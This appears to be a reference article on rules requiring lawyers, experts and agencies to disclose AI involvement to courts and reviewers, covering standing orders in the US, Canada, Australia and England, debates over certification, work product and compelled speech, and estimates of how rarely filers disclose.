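# Disclosing AI involvement to the judge, regulator or board that reviews a decision

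## What it means to tell a reviewer about AI, and what telling is meant to achieve

Disclosing AI involvement means telling whoever must judge a document, a piece of evidence or an official decision that artificial intelligence helped produce it. US judges began to require this of lawyers in May 2023, as Grossman, Grimm and Brown recount in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023). Days earlier, *The New York Times* had reported on *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in which a lawyer relied on ChatGPT and cited court decisions that do not exist. Courts in Canada and Australia have since created their own disclosure duties. The question of disclosure also arises with police reports, applications for a regulator's approval, and the risk scores that some judges see before they set bail or pass sentence.

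### One file, three uses of AI

Suppose a federal health insurance programme in the United States stops paying a pharmacist. The agency in charge uses software to score pharmacies for likely fraud. Hers scored 87 out of 100, the software recommended suspension, and an official approved it. She thinks the real cause is sloppy coding by her billing company. She asks a federal court to set aside the suspension and make the billing company pay for her lost income.

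Her lawyer drafts the brief (the written argument) with a chatbot. He gives it the facts, rewrites perhaps half of its draft, looks up the cases and signs. Her accountant, who will testify as an expert witness, uses a machine-learning model to sort 60,000 insurance claims into correctly and wrongly coded. He checks a few hundred by hand, calculates the lost income from the result, and asks a chatbot to tidy his English. The agency sends the court the papers it had when it decided, with the score on page 212, and one judge reads all of these documents.

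The judge is the *reviewer*, the person or body that must accept, reject or weigh what comes before it. In other cases the reviewer could be a jury, a regulator, a research ethics board or an appeal tribunal. A *filer* is whoever puts a document, evidence or a recommendation in front of the reviewer, so the lawyer, the accountant and the agency are all filers here. Roles can change from one stage to the next. The official who received the fraud unit's score and signed off was the reviewer at that stage, but that official's agency is now a filer.

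*Disclosure* means telling the reviewer that AI contributed. A lawyer could do this with a single line on the first page, or by naming the chatbot and marking the passages it drafted. *Certification* is a signed statement that a human has checked the content, and it may reveal nothing about AI. The earliest of the US orders, from Judge Brantley Starr in Texas, asked lawyers to certify either that generative AI (the kind that writes text or makes images) would draft no part of any filing, or that a human would check whatever it drafted. A lawyer can sign that certificate without telling the judge which of the two applies. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a New York model rule under which filing a paper certifies that the filer has reviewed it.

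*Notice* means telling the other side early. The pharmacist's team would tell the billing company months before trial that a model sorted the claims, so that the company's expert could test it. If the judge and the company first learn about the model from a footnote on the morning of the hearing, the accountant has disclosed it but, for practical purposes, has given no notice.

If page 212 reads only "fraud indicator: 87", the judge may well take the number for an official's estimate and not realize that software produced it.

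### What the AI contributed

AI wrote text in the brief. It produced facts in the accountant's report, since no human looked at most of the 60,000 claims, and the expert's opinion on lost income relies on those facts. It recommended the outcome in the agency's file.

Some courts already treat the use of AI in writing differently from its use on facts. The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) requires disclosure when generative AI has summarised or analysed the information behind a witness's statement of fact or opinion. For written argument, the court mostly expects the responsible person to have confirmed that the authorities exist and support the point. In the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI*, representatives of the County Court of Victoria made a similar distinction for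 experts. They saw no value in hearing about predictive text or grammar tools, but wanted to know about AI that formed part of the basis for the opinion.

How a reviewer would find a mistake depends on how AI was used. A clerk can look up a doubtful citation in a minute or two. Finding a wrongly sorted insurance claim takes the underlying data, because the mistake may not show in the accountant's report. When AI recommends an outcome, the reviewer first has to understand what the number means. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (2025) points out that many risk assessments in use do not separate arrests for felonies from arrests for misdemeanours, so a judge who knew all about the software's role could still misread "high risk".

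The categories can overlap, since a chatbot that writes a brief may also have chosen its argument. The accountant used AI in two ways, and "AI assisted in preparing this report" would cover both the harmless use and the important one without distinguishing them. For some documents the words themselves are the evidence, and the law's different kinds of promise become relevant there.

### Signatures, oaths, evidence and the record

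Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court paper in a US federal civil case, including a person without a lawyer, vouches for it after a reasonable inquiry. The signer certifies that the paper serves no improper purpose, that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims and denials have support. The version of the rule in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc* (1991) already treated a signature as certifying that the signer had read the paper and inquired into it. A judge can punish a signer who violates the rule, however the signer produced the text, so Rule 11 requires certification but not disclosure of AI use. The Supreme Court of Victoria takes much the same position in its practice note on AI, which makes court users responsible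 for their documents whether or not they used AI.

An affidavit differs from a brief in that the person making it swears that the facts in it are true and known to her. Suppose the pharmacist uses a chatbot to prepare an affidavit about when the payments stopped. She types "I think it was around March", and the chatbot changes this to "In March". March may be right, and her lawyer could honestly put it in a brief if the bank statements support it, but the affidavit now misstates what she remembers. This is why rule-makers tend to be stricter with witnesses than with lawyers. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper from an advisory body for England and Wales, proposes that a brief need only name the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it, but that a witness statement for trial should include a declaration that AI did not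 generate its content.

The reviewer then makes two separate judgments about evidence. *Admissibility* is whether she may consider it, and *weight* is how much it counts if she does. If the billing company shows that the accountant's model is unreliable, the judge may exclude the report, or she may admit it and believe only some of it. US rule-makers have proposed an evidence rule, Rule 707, on when machine output is admissible. A brief is argument, not evidence, so neither judgment applies to it in the same way. The judge tests it by reading the cases and questioning the lawyer.

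A court reviewing an official decision often asks only whether the official acted lawfully and reasonably on the material they had at the time, known as the *record*. An expert at a hearing can explain how a model works, but a judge working from the record may never learn what the agency failed to write down about the software. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), which deals with the use of AI in judging, argues for a log that lets the parties and appeal courts examine how a system reached its output. The same reasoning seems to apply to agencies.

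### Four things disclosure could do

Judges and rule-makers give several reasons, sometimes in the same document, why the lawyer, the accountant and the agency should disclose their use of AI. Evidence that disclosure achieves one of these aims may have no bearing on the others.

One hope is that disclosure will lead the reviewer to check in the right place. Representatives of the Judicial College of Victoria told the Victorian Law Reform Commission that a principal purpose, for the person receiving the disclosure, is to flag possible fictitious statements or problems with evidence. The Civil Justice Council thinks a declaration on papers from people without lawyers might at least alert the court in the same way, though it reaches no firm view. On the pharmacist's file, the judge's clerk would see that a chatbot drafted the second half of the brief and start with the citations there. Disclosure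 works this way only if reviewers who know about the AI check more than reviewers who don't, or spend the same time on riskier pages, and catch more errors as a result. A judge may trust a brief less after reading the disclosure without increasing her *scrutiny*, the checking she actually does. Disclosure also has to distinguish some filings from others. The Commission expects that a blanket duty would decay into box-ticking, because AI is now part of ordinary office software. If every brief carried a warning, a clerk wouldn't know where to begin.

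Disclosure might instead change how much the reviewer believes. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Khan*, an Australian case, Justice Mossop put little weight on a character reference from the offender's brother because it looked like the work of a program such as ChatGPT. The Commission's earlier consultation paper, *Developing guidelines for the use of AI in Victoria's courts and tribunals*, quotes court guidelines that called for disclosure where it was needed to judge the weight of a document. The same guidelines included an assurance to people without lawyers that a statement about AI would not detract from the merits of what they filed. These two positions are consistent only if disclosure lowers the weight of some documents and not others. A measured fall in weight would therefore not be enough to show that disclosure helps. The accountant's model might code claims more accurately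 than a tired human, and a judge who cut every AI-assisted figure by a third would then end up further from the truth. The weight would have to fall more for bad material than for good, and the reviewer's final decisions would have to improve.

Disclosure can have an effect through the billing company, even if the judge does nothing differently. Once the company knows about the model, it can ask for the data, hire its own expert and cross-examine the accountant. A 2023 order by Judge Stephen Vaden of the US Court of International Trade provides for this kind of response: after a filer discloses, any party may ask the court for whatever relief the facts seem to warrant. Evidence that disclosure works this way would include opponents making such requests, and challenges that change what a court admits or awards. In the pharmacist's case, suppose the company's expert tests 500 claims and finds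 that the model has marked ordinary prescription refills as errors, and the judge admits the expert's report and reduces the figure. Such challenges cost money. The pharmacist has the same right to attack the fraud score, but knowing about the software may do her little good if she can't pay someone who understands it.

The last possibility is that a duty to disclose makes filers more careful before anyone reads the disclosure. A lawyer who must sign a statement about AI may look up every case the night before filing instead of skimming them. If so, filings under such a duty should contain fewer errors than comparable filings without one, even in front of judges who ignore the statements. Comparable filings are hard to find, though, because a court that has just had a bad experience with invented cases is probably more likely to impose the duty. Filers might also respond by not disclosing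 their AI use. Grossman and colleagues doubt that the duty would make lawyers much more careful. If the penalties under Rule 11 do not deter a careless lawyer, they find it hard to see what an individual judge's order would add. The Civil Justice Council worries more specifically that naming the AI tool could suggest that responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the tool.

Courts can also have their own reasons for wanting disclosure. The Federal Court of Australia wants it partly to learn how people use generative AI in its proceedings and to revise its practice note accordingly. That information would be useful even if disclosure never affected a case.

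### When the label reassures

Much of this assumes that the reviewer will take "AI helped" as a warning. That is probably true when a chatbot wrote the text, but when AI produced a score, the reviewer may take it more as a reason to trust the decision.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes it as over-reliance that can persist despite contradictory information. The official who suspended the pharmacist had such information, a letter from her blaming the billing company, and approved the recommendation anyway. That might be automation bias, or the official might have read the letter, found it weak and happened to agree with the software. Nobody can tell which from one decision. To detect the bias, a researcher has to give reviewers some wrong recommendations, because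 agreement with correct ones shows very little. The researcher then compares how often these reviewers make the recommended mistake with how often reviewers who saw no recommendation make it.

The judge could be influenced in the same way. If the agency tells her that its software learned from years of fraud cases, she may examine the 87 more closely, or she may rely on it more than she would have relied on an official's hunch. Here she has little to examine, because the record contains the number, the pharmacist's letter and the official's initials, but no account of what the software counted. She sends the suspension back to the agency and asks it to explain.

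## Court orders on AI in filings: what they require and the case against them

The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, cited six cases that ChatGPT had invented. When neither the judge nor the other side could find them, the lawyer filed copies of the decisions, which were also invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. He also ordered them to write to the real judges whose names appeared on the opinions, as Paykin (2026) recounts in *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*.

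Judge Castel needed only Rule 11, the existing duty that lawyers take on when they sign a filing. A few weeks earlier, Judge Brantley Starr had added to that duty. His certificate, quoted in Reason's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*, requires the human check to use print reporters (the bound volumes of court decisions) or a traditional legal database, so asking a second chatbot would not satisfy it. Courts have since been choosing between relying on the existing rule and adding to it, and some have changed their minds.

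### What the orders require

Judge Starr's certificate came in a *standing order*, an instruction that applies to every case before the judge who issues it. Judge Vaden issued one at the Court of International Trade on 8 June 2023, and Judge Jane Restani's *Order on Artificial Intelligence* repeats his wording for her cases. Judge Kobayashi's *Disclosure and Certification Requirements*, in Hawaii's federal court, is shorter. On 7 May 2024 the Federal Court of Canada issued a notice covering all its cases, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024). In Colorado, federal judge Wang's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings* (2025) requires a statement in every filing she receives.

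The Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), known as order 26-04, took effect in the state trial courts of Miami-Dade County on 15 January 2026. A federal judge in Orlando issued the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 27 May. Although it is titled a standing order, it governs the filings in a single case.

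| Order | Trigger | What the filer must disclose | What the filer certifies | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Vaden, 2023 (also Restani) | Text drafted with a generative program from ordinary-language prompts | The program and the passages | That no confidential information reached anyone unauthorised | Opponents may seek relief |
| Kobayashi | Any generative AI in preparing a document | AI use and the specific tool | Accuracy of the AI-drafted portions, including citations | Possible sanctions |
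| Federal Court of Canada, 2024 | Content that AI created or generated | AI use, with paragraph numbers if only part is affected | Nothing | None |
| Wang, 2025 | Every filing | Use or non-use | Human review of AI language; real citations | Striking, with leave to refile |
| Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida, January 2026 | Any generative AI in preparing a filing | That AI was used | Independent checking of all facts, authority and citations | Striking, denial of relief, fines, contempt, referral to the Bar |
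| U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, May 2026 | Every filing | Use or non-use, with a description of any use | That the signer read every case, if AI was used | Striking, denial of relief, possible prosecution for a false statement |

Judge Michael Baylson of Pennsylvania issued the broadest order, which dates from 2023 and appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Another Federal Judge Issues a Standing Order*. It covers any artificial intelligence, generative or not, used "in any way" to prepare a filing. Judge Kobayashi's order covers only generative AI, but it would still apply to a lawyer who asks a chatbot for counter-arguments and then writes every word herself. Judge Vaden's order would not apply to her, because it covers text drafted with AI. The Canadian notice has the most detailed test. A filer must declare AI use when the AI's role resembles that of a co-author,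 but not when a tool only criticised or suggested changes to a human's text and the human then decided what to do.

Judge Wang and the Orlando judge partly avoid the trigger problem by requiring every filing to state whether AI was used, but the filer still has to know whether it was.

The statements also differ in how much they help the clerk who checks the filing. A Canadian declaration that AI generated paragraphs 20 to 30 helps her far more than "AI was used" on a forty-page brief. The Northern District of Texas, Judge Starr's own district, now has a local rule that falls between the two in detail. According to Yeary, a lawyer who surveyed such orders in April 2026, the disclosure goes on the first page under a set heading, and the filer identifies the AI-written parts only if the judge asks. Some judges want more. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang in California has filers identify the tools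 they used for drafting and keep a record of the passages in case he wants it, while Judge John Cronan in New York wants a detailed account of how the filer verified the tool's output.

The certifications also protect against different harms. Judge Vaden's covers secrecy, which makes sense in a court that handles companies' confidential trade data, but it contains no promise that the citations are real. The Canadian declaration certifies nothing, though the notice urges filers to verify AI content and leaves the signer responsible for accuracy. In Orlando, a filer who used AI swears to having read every case, but the certificate has no sworn statement about factual claims or quotations from the evidence, so invented testimony would still fall under Rule 11.

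Usually the person who signs the filing makes the statement, which leaves open what happens when someone else did the drafting. Civil Beat (2025) reported on a Honolulu lawyer who blamed an invented case on his associate, who had drafted the brief with an AI program. The lawyer had not checked the citations. Judge Wang's order requires everyone who contributed to the drafting to sign, so the associate would have had to sign too. The Orlando order instead holds the signer responsible for the document, whoever wrote it. Under a separate Canadian provision, a lawyer who takes over a case and inherits old drafts must make best efforts to find out whether AI wrote any of them.

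If a filing doesn't comply, Judge Wang will usually do no more than make the filer try again. The Orlando judge accepts only his exact wording because, he says, deciding whether similar wording is good enough would waste the court's time. He also gave everyone in the case ten days to certify or withdraw their earlier filings.

A few judges ban AI instead. The *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*, from Judge Christopher Boyko of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, bans the use of AI in preparing any filing but exempts what a lawyer finds through Westlaw, LexisNexis, Google or Bing. Judge Michael Newman's ban, in the Southern District of Ohio, also exempts Microsoft's office programs, according to Yeary. Microsoft now sells its Copilot assistant inside those programs, so the exemption, read literally, allows much of what the ban was meant to prevent.

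### One brief under three orders

Suppose the pharmacist's lawyer writes his next brief himself. He runs the draft through Grammarly, which fixes commas and verb endings and suggests smoother wording for one sentence, which he types in. For research he asks Lexis+ AI, a version of the legal database that answers in written paragraphs, and it describes five cases. He reads all five cases and cites three, but he doesn't put any of the AI's paragraphs in the brief.

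A lawyer who used Lexis+ AI in preparing a filing, but not to draft or significantly revise it, probably has to disclose that under Miami-Dade's order 26-04, because the tool generates text. *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, by Benjamin, a county court judge there, is ambiguous on this point. It lists Lexis+ AI among the tools that require disclosure, but refers to filers who use them to draft or significantly revise. It exempts Grammarly's ordinary corrections but not its generative features. A cautious lawyer would add the disclosure statement and certify that he has verified everything in the brief.

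In the Orlando case he has to disclose. The order exempts the "traditional" use of Lexis for research, but a written answer from an AI assistant is hard to call traditional. If he is unsure, the order requires him to disclose. So he copies out the longer certificate and describes both tools in the blank. He may add that he doesn't know whether Grammarly qualifies. He also swears under penalty of perjury that he read every case.

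In the Federal Court of Canada, he would not have to declare his use of AI. The court's notice does not cover document-editing programs, a person considered the one suggested sentence before typing it in, and the research tool contributed no content to the brief. If he had pasted in one of the tool's paragraphs, he would have had to declare it by paragraph number.

The brief and the care taken in preparing it are the same in all three courts, so any differences among the three statements would mostly reflect the courts' orders.

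Miami-Dade's judges evidently saw the difficulty. On 19 May 2026 they replaced 26-04 with 26-15, the Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). The new order required disclosure only when generative AI drafted or generated content that went into the filing. It exempted AI research platforms used solely for routine research, and generative tools used solely for grammar, spelling or clarity. Under this order, the lawyer above would have had nothing to disclose. Less than four weeks later, Florida's Supreme Court abolished all such local orders.

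### How common the orders are

In February 2024 the legal news service Law360 counted 23 orders on AI, from about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal judges, in *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*. Paykin cites Law360 for a figure of about 16% in the same month, which does not match that count. By November 2025 hundreds of state and federal judges had issued or amended orders, rules or guidance on AI, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025).

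The most recent count comes from a tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*. On 27 November 2026 it listed 224 entries that require disclosure, verification or both, 6 that prohibit AI, and 522 that suggest caution, up from 145, 5 and 357 on 22 June. The rise of more than half in the first category probably overstates the change in the courts, because the tracker added separate sections for state appellate and supreme courts in the meantime and its entries include decisions in individual cases as well as standing orders. It also puts disclosure and verification in one category, so it doesn't show how many courts require disclosure of AI use and how many require only that citations be checked.

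### The signature as an alternative

The usual argument against these orders is that lawyers already vouch for a filing when they sign it. Paykin counts six existing ways for New York courts to deal with a lawyer who files a brief like the one in *Mata*, including fines, disciplinary rules and a deceit statute with roots in 1275. He also notes that courts have punished people without any AI rule. A New York appeal court fined a lawyer and a client in January 2026 over 23 invented cases, a disciplinary judge in Colorado suspended a lawyer, and a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers from a very large injury firm whose in-house AI tool had made up eight cases.

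The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit proposed its own rule before accepting this argument. The draft would have required every filer to certify either that no generative AI had helped draft the document or that a human had reviewed and approved the AI's output. Thirteen judges, professors and practitioners commented, and many of them thought the existing rules already covered the matter, as the Fifth Circuit (2026) later recounted in *Fletcher v. Experian*. A subcommittee recommended dropping the proposal. In the notice that replaced it, *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court reminded lawyers to check their filings and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse an otherwise punishable offence. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois withdrew his order on AI in filings after almost a year. He told a panel that he had come to find it unnecessary and slightly burdensome, according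 to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

New York's state courts made the same choice as a matter of policy. Under the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), in effect since 1 June 2026, filers should not have to disclose AI use in their papers, because their duties are the same whether or not they used it. Judges may still write their own rules, and the court system encourages a model text that requires checking but not disclosure. The policy does not cover evidence.

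Florida went further and banned such requirements in its state courts. Its Supreme Court found the concerns behind local disclosure orders reasonable but objected to the patchwork they created. The court's *In re* order (2026), issued on 28 May 2026, forbade state courts to require AI disclosure or certification by any means from 15 June. Circuits began rescinding their orders, and the Eighteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida's *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026) withdrew that court's on 1 June. The ban does not bind federal courts. The federal judge in Orlando had issued his order one day earlier, so a lawyer there could have to swear to AI use in that federal case but face no such requirement in state court.

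In place of the local orders, Florida now has every signer vouch that the legal authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". Black (2026), in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, calls this close to absurd because lawyers always had to rely on real cases, and she blames incompetence rather than technology. She has a point about lawyers, but the new promise is stricter than the older one. Under the Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, signers promise that a document has good grounds only to the best of their knowledge and belief, while the promise about authorities has no such qualification. A signer who sincerely trusted a chatbot's false citation could argue that he kept the old promise, but he has plainly broken the new one.

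England and Wales has so far relied on existing duties too. In *Ayinde*, decided together with a second case of invented citations, the judges held that lawyers' duties to the court and to their regulators were sufficient, and they declined to impose a general disclosure requirement. The Civil Justice Council's proposal to treat briefs lightly and witness statements strictly fits that decision. The Supreme Court of New South Wales makes a similar but sharper distinction in a practice note in force since February 2025. Lawyers may use generative AI on written submissions if they verify that the authorities exist and are accurate and relevant, and they may not rely solely on a generative tool to do so. The court bars AI-generated content in affidavits and witness statements, which must include a statement that no part of them was generated by AI.

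In defence of disclosure, the Federal Court of Canada points out that lawyers owe duties as officers of the court that people representing themselves do not, and that it would be unfair to impose AI duties only on people representing themselves. This is a good reason in Canada, but it doesn't apply in US federal courts, where Rule 11 already binds anyone who signs a filing.

The Orlando judge's reason for requiring a certificate is cost. A filer can produce a brief with AI almost for free, and the court then spends public money discovering that a case does not exist. A signed certificate lets him punish the filer after the court has spent the money, but it is less clear how it avoids the expense. A filer who lies about the cases, or never read them, will presumably sign the certificate too, and the clerk will still have to look them up.

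Judge Kang's reason seems stronger. He told Law360 that lawyers keep asking to be let off because they didn't know AI could make up cases, and he sees his order as a way to teach them. Lawyers who must read an order before filing can hardly make that excuse. But courts can teach lawyers about AI without requiring disclosure. Florida's judges can still warn filers about it, and New York's model rule includes a warning but no disclosure requirement.

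The number of invented cases is weak evidence for either side. Paykin reports more than 1,394 incidents worldwide by mid-2026 in a database kept by Damien Charlotin. Existing duties evidently did not prevent them, but many came after the first disclosure orders, and AI use grew enormously in the same years. Grossman and colleagues' doubt that a judge's order would change the behavior of a lawyer who ignores Rule 11 remains unanswered. Comparing similar courts with and without a disclosure duty might settle the question.

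### Defining AI when it is in every program

A disclosure duty has to be clear about when it applies. Paykin's main example of one that isn't is A.8546, a bill before the New York legislature in mid-2026, which would require a separate affidavit with any paper that generative AI helped to draft. The bill defines generative AI so broadly that it covers spell-checkers, machine translation, the software that makes a scanned exhibit searchable, and the calendar on a lawyer's phone. Carolyn Elefant, commenting earlier on the Fifth Circuit's draft, raised the subtler question of when a lawyer has "used" AI at all. A lawyer may read a suggested sentence and reject it, or accept it and rewrite it until only a few of its words remain.

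A good definition can solve part of this problem. The Canadian notice depends on whether AI content ended up in the document, so a rejected suggestion clearly doesn't count. It is less clear whether an accepted sentence counts if only three of its words survive. Under Judge Wang's certification it would, since she covers AI language even if a human later edited it.

It is harder to write a definition that deals with the spread of AI into ordinary software. Judge Benjamin's rule of thumb is that lawyers should disclose tools that create content but not tools that find or correct it. He says Grammarly and Microsoft Word fit both categories, depending on which feature is running, and a lawyer may not notice the change. In a 2024 ethics opinion that Paykin quotes, the New York City Bar Association observed that Word, Westlaw, Lexis and search engines already contained generative AI, and said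 it did not intend for lawyers to disclose such routine use. Two years later, an exemption for "traditional" research covers a shrinking share of what lawyers do with Westlaw and Lexis.

The Orlando judge's rule that filers should disclose when in doubt gives them a safe answer, but it also means the same "AI was used" certificate will appear on briefs where AI only checked the commas and on briefs that a chatbot wrote entirely. The description of the use that he requires distinguishes the two, which a bare statement like Miami-Dade's would not.

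### Whether disclosure exposes a lawyer's preparation

US law protects *work product*, the material that lawyers and parties prepare for a lawsuit, so that an opponent can't read their strategy. Critics worry that if a lawyer must name the AI tool and mark the passages written with it, the other side may next ask for the prompts, which can reveal the weakness that concerned the lawyer.

A ruling about a client's use of AI made this fear concrete. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on his possible defence. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents from his home. In February 2026, Rakoff (2026) held in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected them. Privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer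 and its privacy policy at the time let Anthropic pass on what users typed. Work product protection did not apply because Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude and the documents did not reflect their strategy when he made them.

Judge Rakoff's ruling on Heppner's prompts doesn't extend to a lawyer who drafts a brief with a chatbot. He stressed that the work product doctrine exists above all to protect lawyers' thinking, so a lawyer's own prompts have a much better claim to protection than Heppner's. He also allowed that if counsel had directed the work, Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent for privilege purposes.

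A magistrate judge in Colorado soon declined to extend *Heppner* to people without lawyers. In *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026), a man suing his former employer refused to name the AI tool he was using. The judge held that the work-product doctrine protects the AI-assisted preparation of someone who represents himself, because he is both party and advocate, and that using a chatbot does not by itself give up that protection. But she ordered him to name any tool he had entered the company's confidential information into, because he hadn't shown how the name would reveal his strategy.

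That distinction answers most of the objection. A bare statement about AI use reveals no strategy, and naming the tool very rarely does. In *Whiting*, a case about fake citations, a federal appeals court went further and held that an order to disclose AI use infringes neither privilege nor work product, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog. The answer is less certain for marked passages, because they show which arguments the lawyer gave to a machine. The Colorado judge also left open whether a choice of tools could ever be protected. The worry is most serious for orders like Judge Kang's, which requires filers to keep their prompts. But the prompts are kept to show that filers guarded confidential material, which is very different from giving them to an opponent.

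### Compelled speech and people without lawyers

The plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, a Colorado case, tried to have the duty struck down altogether. He argued that the court's standing order on AI violated the First Amendment by forcing him to speak, denied him due process and equal protection, intruded on his work product and amounted to legislation by a judge. In April 2026 Judge Wang, who appears to have issued the order herself, rejected these arguments in one paragraph, calling them meritless without giving further reasons.

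*No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) gives the fuller reasoning. Courts already make filers certify their word counts, state when they served a document on the other side, and reveal who paid for an outside group's brief, and these rules generally do not face First Amendment review. A rule that made lawyers profess a belief, such as a mandatory Pledge of Allegiance in every brief, might be different. An AI disclosure states a fact about how a document was produced, which makes it much closer to a word-count certification. One trial judge's short ruling binds no other court, but a higher court seems unlikely to uphold the word-count rule and strike down the AI rule.

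Hessert's complaint about equal treatment deserves more attention than it got, at least as a matter of policy. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can research a brief the traditional way and truthfully certify in Orlando that he used no AI. Someone who can't afford a lawyer or a database and relies on a free chatbot has to sign the other certificate, which warns of criminal prosecution. People without lawyers also account for most of the AI-tainted filings from US courts in Charlotin's database, so a judge may read that certificate with some suspicion before reaching the argument. But as the Colorado magistrate judge recognized in *Morgan*, AI may also make it possible for the first time for ordinary people to act as their own advocates.

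The Federal Court of Canada tries to address the stigma by promising that a declaration will not, in itself, lead it to draw an adverse inference. Judges may struggle to keep that promise if they react to an AI label as participants in experiments often do. Filers may also doubt the promise, and those who expect the label to count against them have a reason to leave it off.

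## How often filers disclose, and what silence tells the court

Almost no filers make the declaration of AI use that the Federal Court of Canada asks for. The court received almost 28,000 filings in 2024, and Paul Crampton, its chief justice at the time, said that "only three or four" of them declared AI use, according to National Magazine's *'If you're going to be using AI, we want to know'*. That is at most about one in 7,000. "Filings" here probably means new cases, since immigration applications alone made up more than 24,000 of them. A case usually contains several documents, so the rate per document would be even lower.

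No other court seems to have published a count. In April 2026, *Canadian Lawyer* sent Canada's courts a survey about generative AI, and 21 of 51 replied (Mach 2026, *Canadian Lawyer survey*). The Federal Court was not among the 21. In the United States, trackers count the orders but not the statements that filers make under them.

### Reminders, then threats

The court announced the duty to declare AI use in December 2023, and by November 2024 it had received two declarations, one in English and one in French. Justice Alan Diner, who chairs the court's technology committee, expected 24,000 cases that year and said the court knew that more than two had used AI. He and a colleague recorded videos explaining when to declare, which the court posted on YouTube. Diner's video had a little over 400 views three days after it went up, when Schmitz (2024) described it in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube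 to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*.

A year later Crampton was still calling the number of declarations disconcerting. Days before he retired in October 2025, he warned that the court would make lawyers who ignored the duty personally pay costs (a contribution to the other side's legal expenses) or face contempt proceedings. Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*, also reports Crampton saying that more than half the people in the room raise their hands when a conference speaker asks who uses AI.

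Crampton had offered three explanations for the missing declarations: people were not using AI to draft, they did not know about the duty, or they were deliberately ignoring it. If they were all complying, only one filing in 7,000 would contain AI content, which is very hard to believe. But the show of hands overstates how many people broke the rule, because a lawyer who uses a chatbot to criticise her own draft would raise her hand even though she has nothing to declare. We also can't tell from the figures how many of those who broke the rule knew about it.

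### What a silent filing is worth

Suppose a share *u* of all filings contains AI content, and a share *d* of those filings disclose it. Call a filing with no disclosure silent. The silent filings with AI content make up *u*(1 − *d*) of the total, and all the silent filings together make up 1 − *ud*. The chance that a silent filing contains AI content is therefore

*u*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ud*).

If *u* is 30%, then 8,400 of the 28,000 Canadian filings contained AI content. At most four disclosed it, which leaves 8,396 among the 27,996 filings without a disclosure. A judge should therefore put the chance that a filing without a disclosure contains AI content at 29.99%, compared with 30% if there were no disclosure rule. If 90% of the filers who used AI content had disclosed it, 840 of the 20,440 filings without a disclosure would contain AI content, or about 4%, and the lack of a disclosure would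 be useful evidence. Even halving the judge's estimate would require nearly 60% of those filers to disclose.

The 30% is an assumption, and the nearest measurements suggest that it is too high for 2024. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran a commercial AI-text detector over 200 US federal complaints (the document that opens a lawsuit) from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged 3.5% of those from 2024 and 18% of those from early 2026. The archive they used has too few complaints from people without lawyers, so they think the true share could be higher. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied only people without lawyers in civil rights and certain other statutory cases. Using a different measure of writing style, he estimated that 13.9% of the complaints they wrote without a standard form were consistent with AI drafting. Neither study covers Canada,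 and both measured complaints rather than legal arguments.

The choice of *u* matters surprisingly little. The table gives the chance that a silent filing contains AI content for several values.

| Share of filings with AI content (*u*) | Four disclosures in 28,000 | Half disclose | 90% disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 18% | 18.0% | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 30.0% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
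| 60% | 60.0% | 42.9% | 13.0% |

In the first column the judge ends up where she began, whatever she believed about AI use beforehand.

The formula is about AI content, which is not the same as error. The few filers who declare AI use have at least read the notice and taken it seriously, so they probably check their citations too. A declared filing may therefore be safer than an undeclared one that a chatbot drafted. A clerk who checked only the declared filings would have looked at four files in 2024, and those were quite possibly among the better ones.

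Orders like Judge Wang's make every filer state whether AI was used, but filers can still answer falsely. The same formula applies to a statement that no AI was used, with *d* as the share of AI users who answer truthfully. *d* should be higher under these orders because a false statement is more serious than an omission, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### How undisclosed use comes to light

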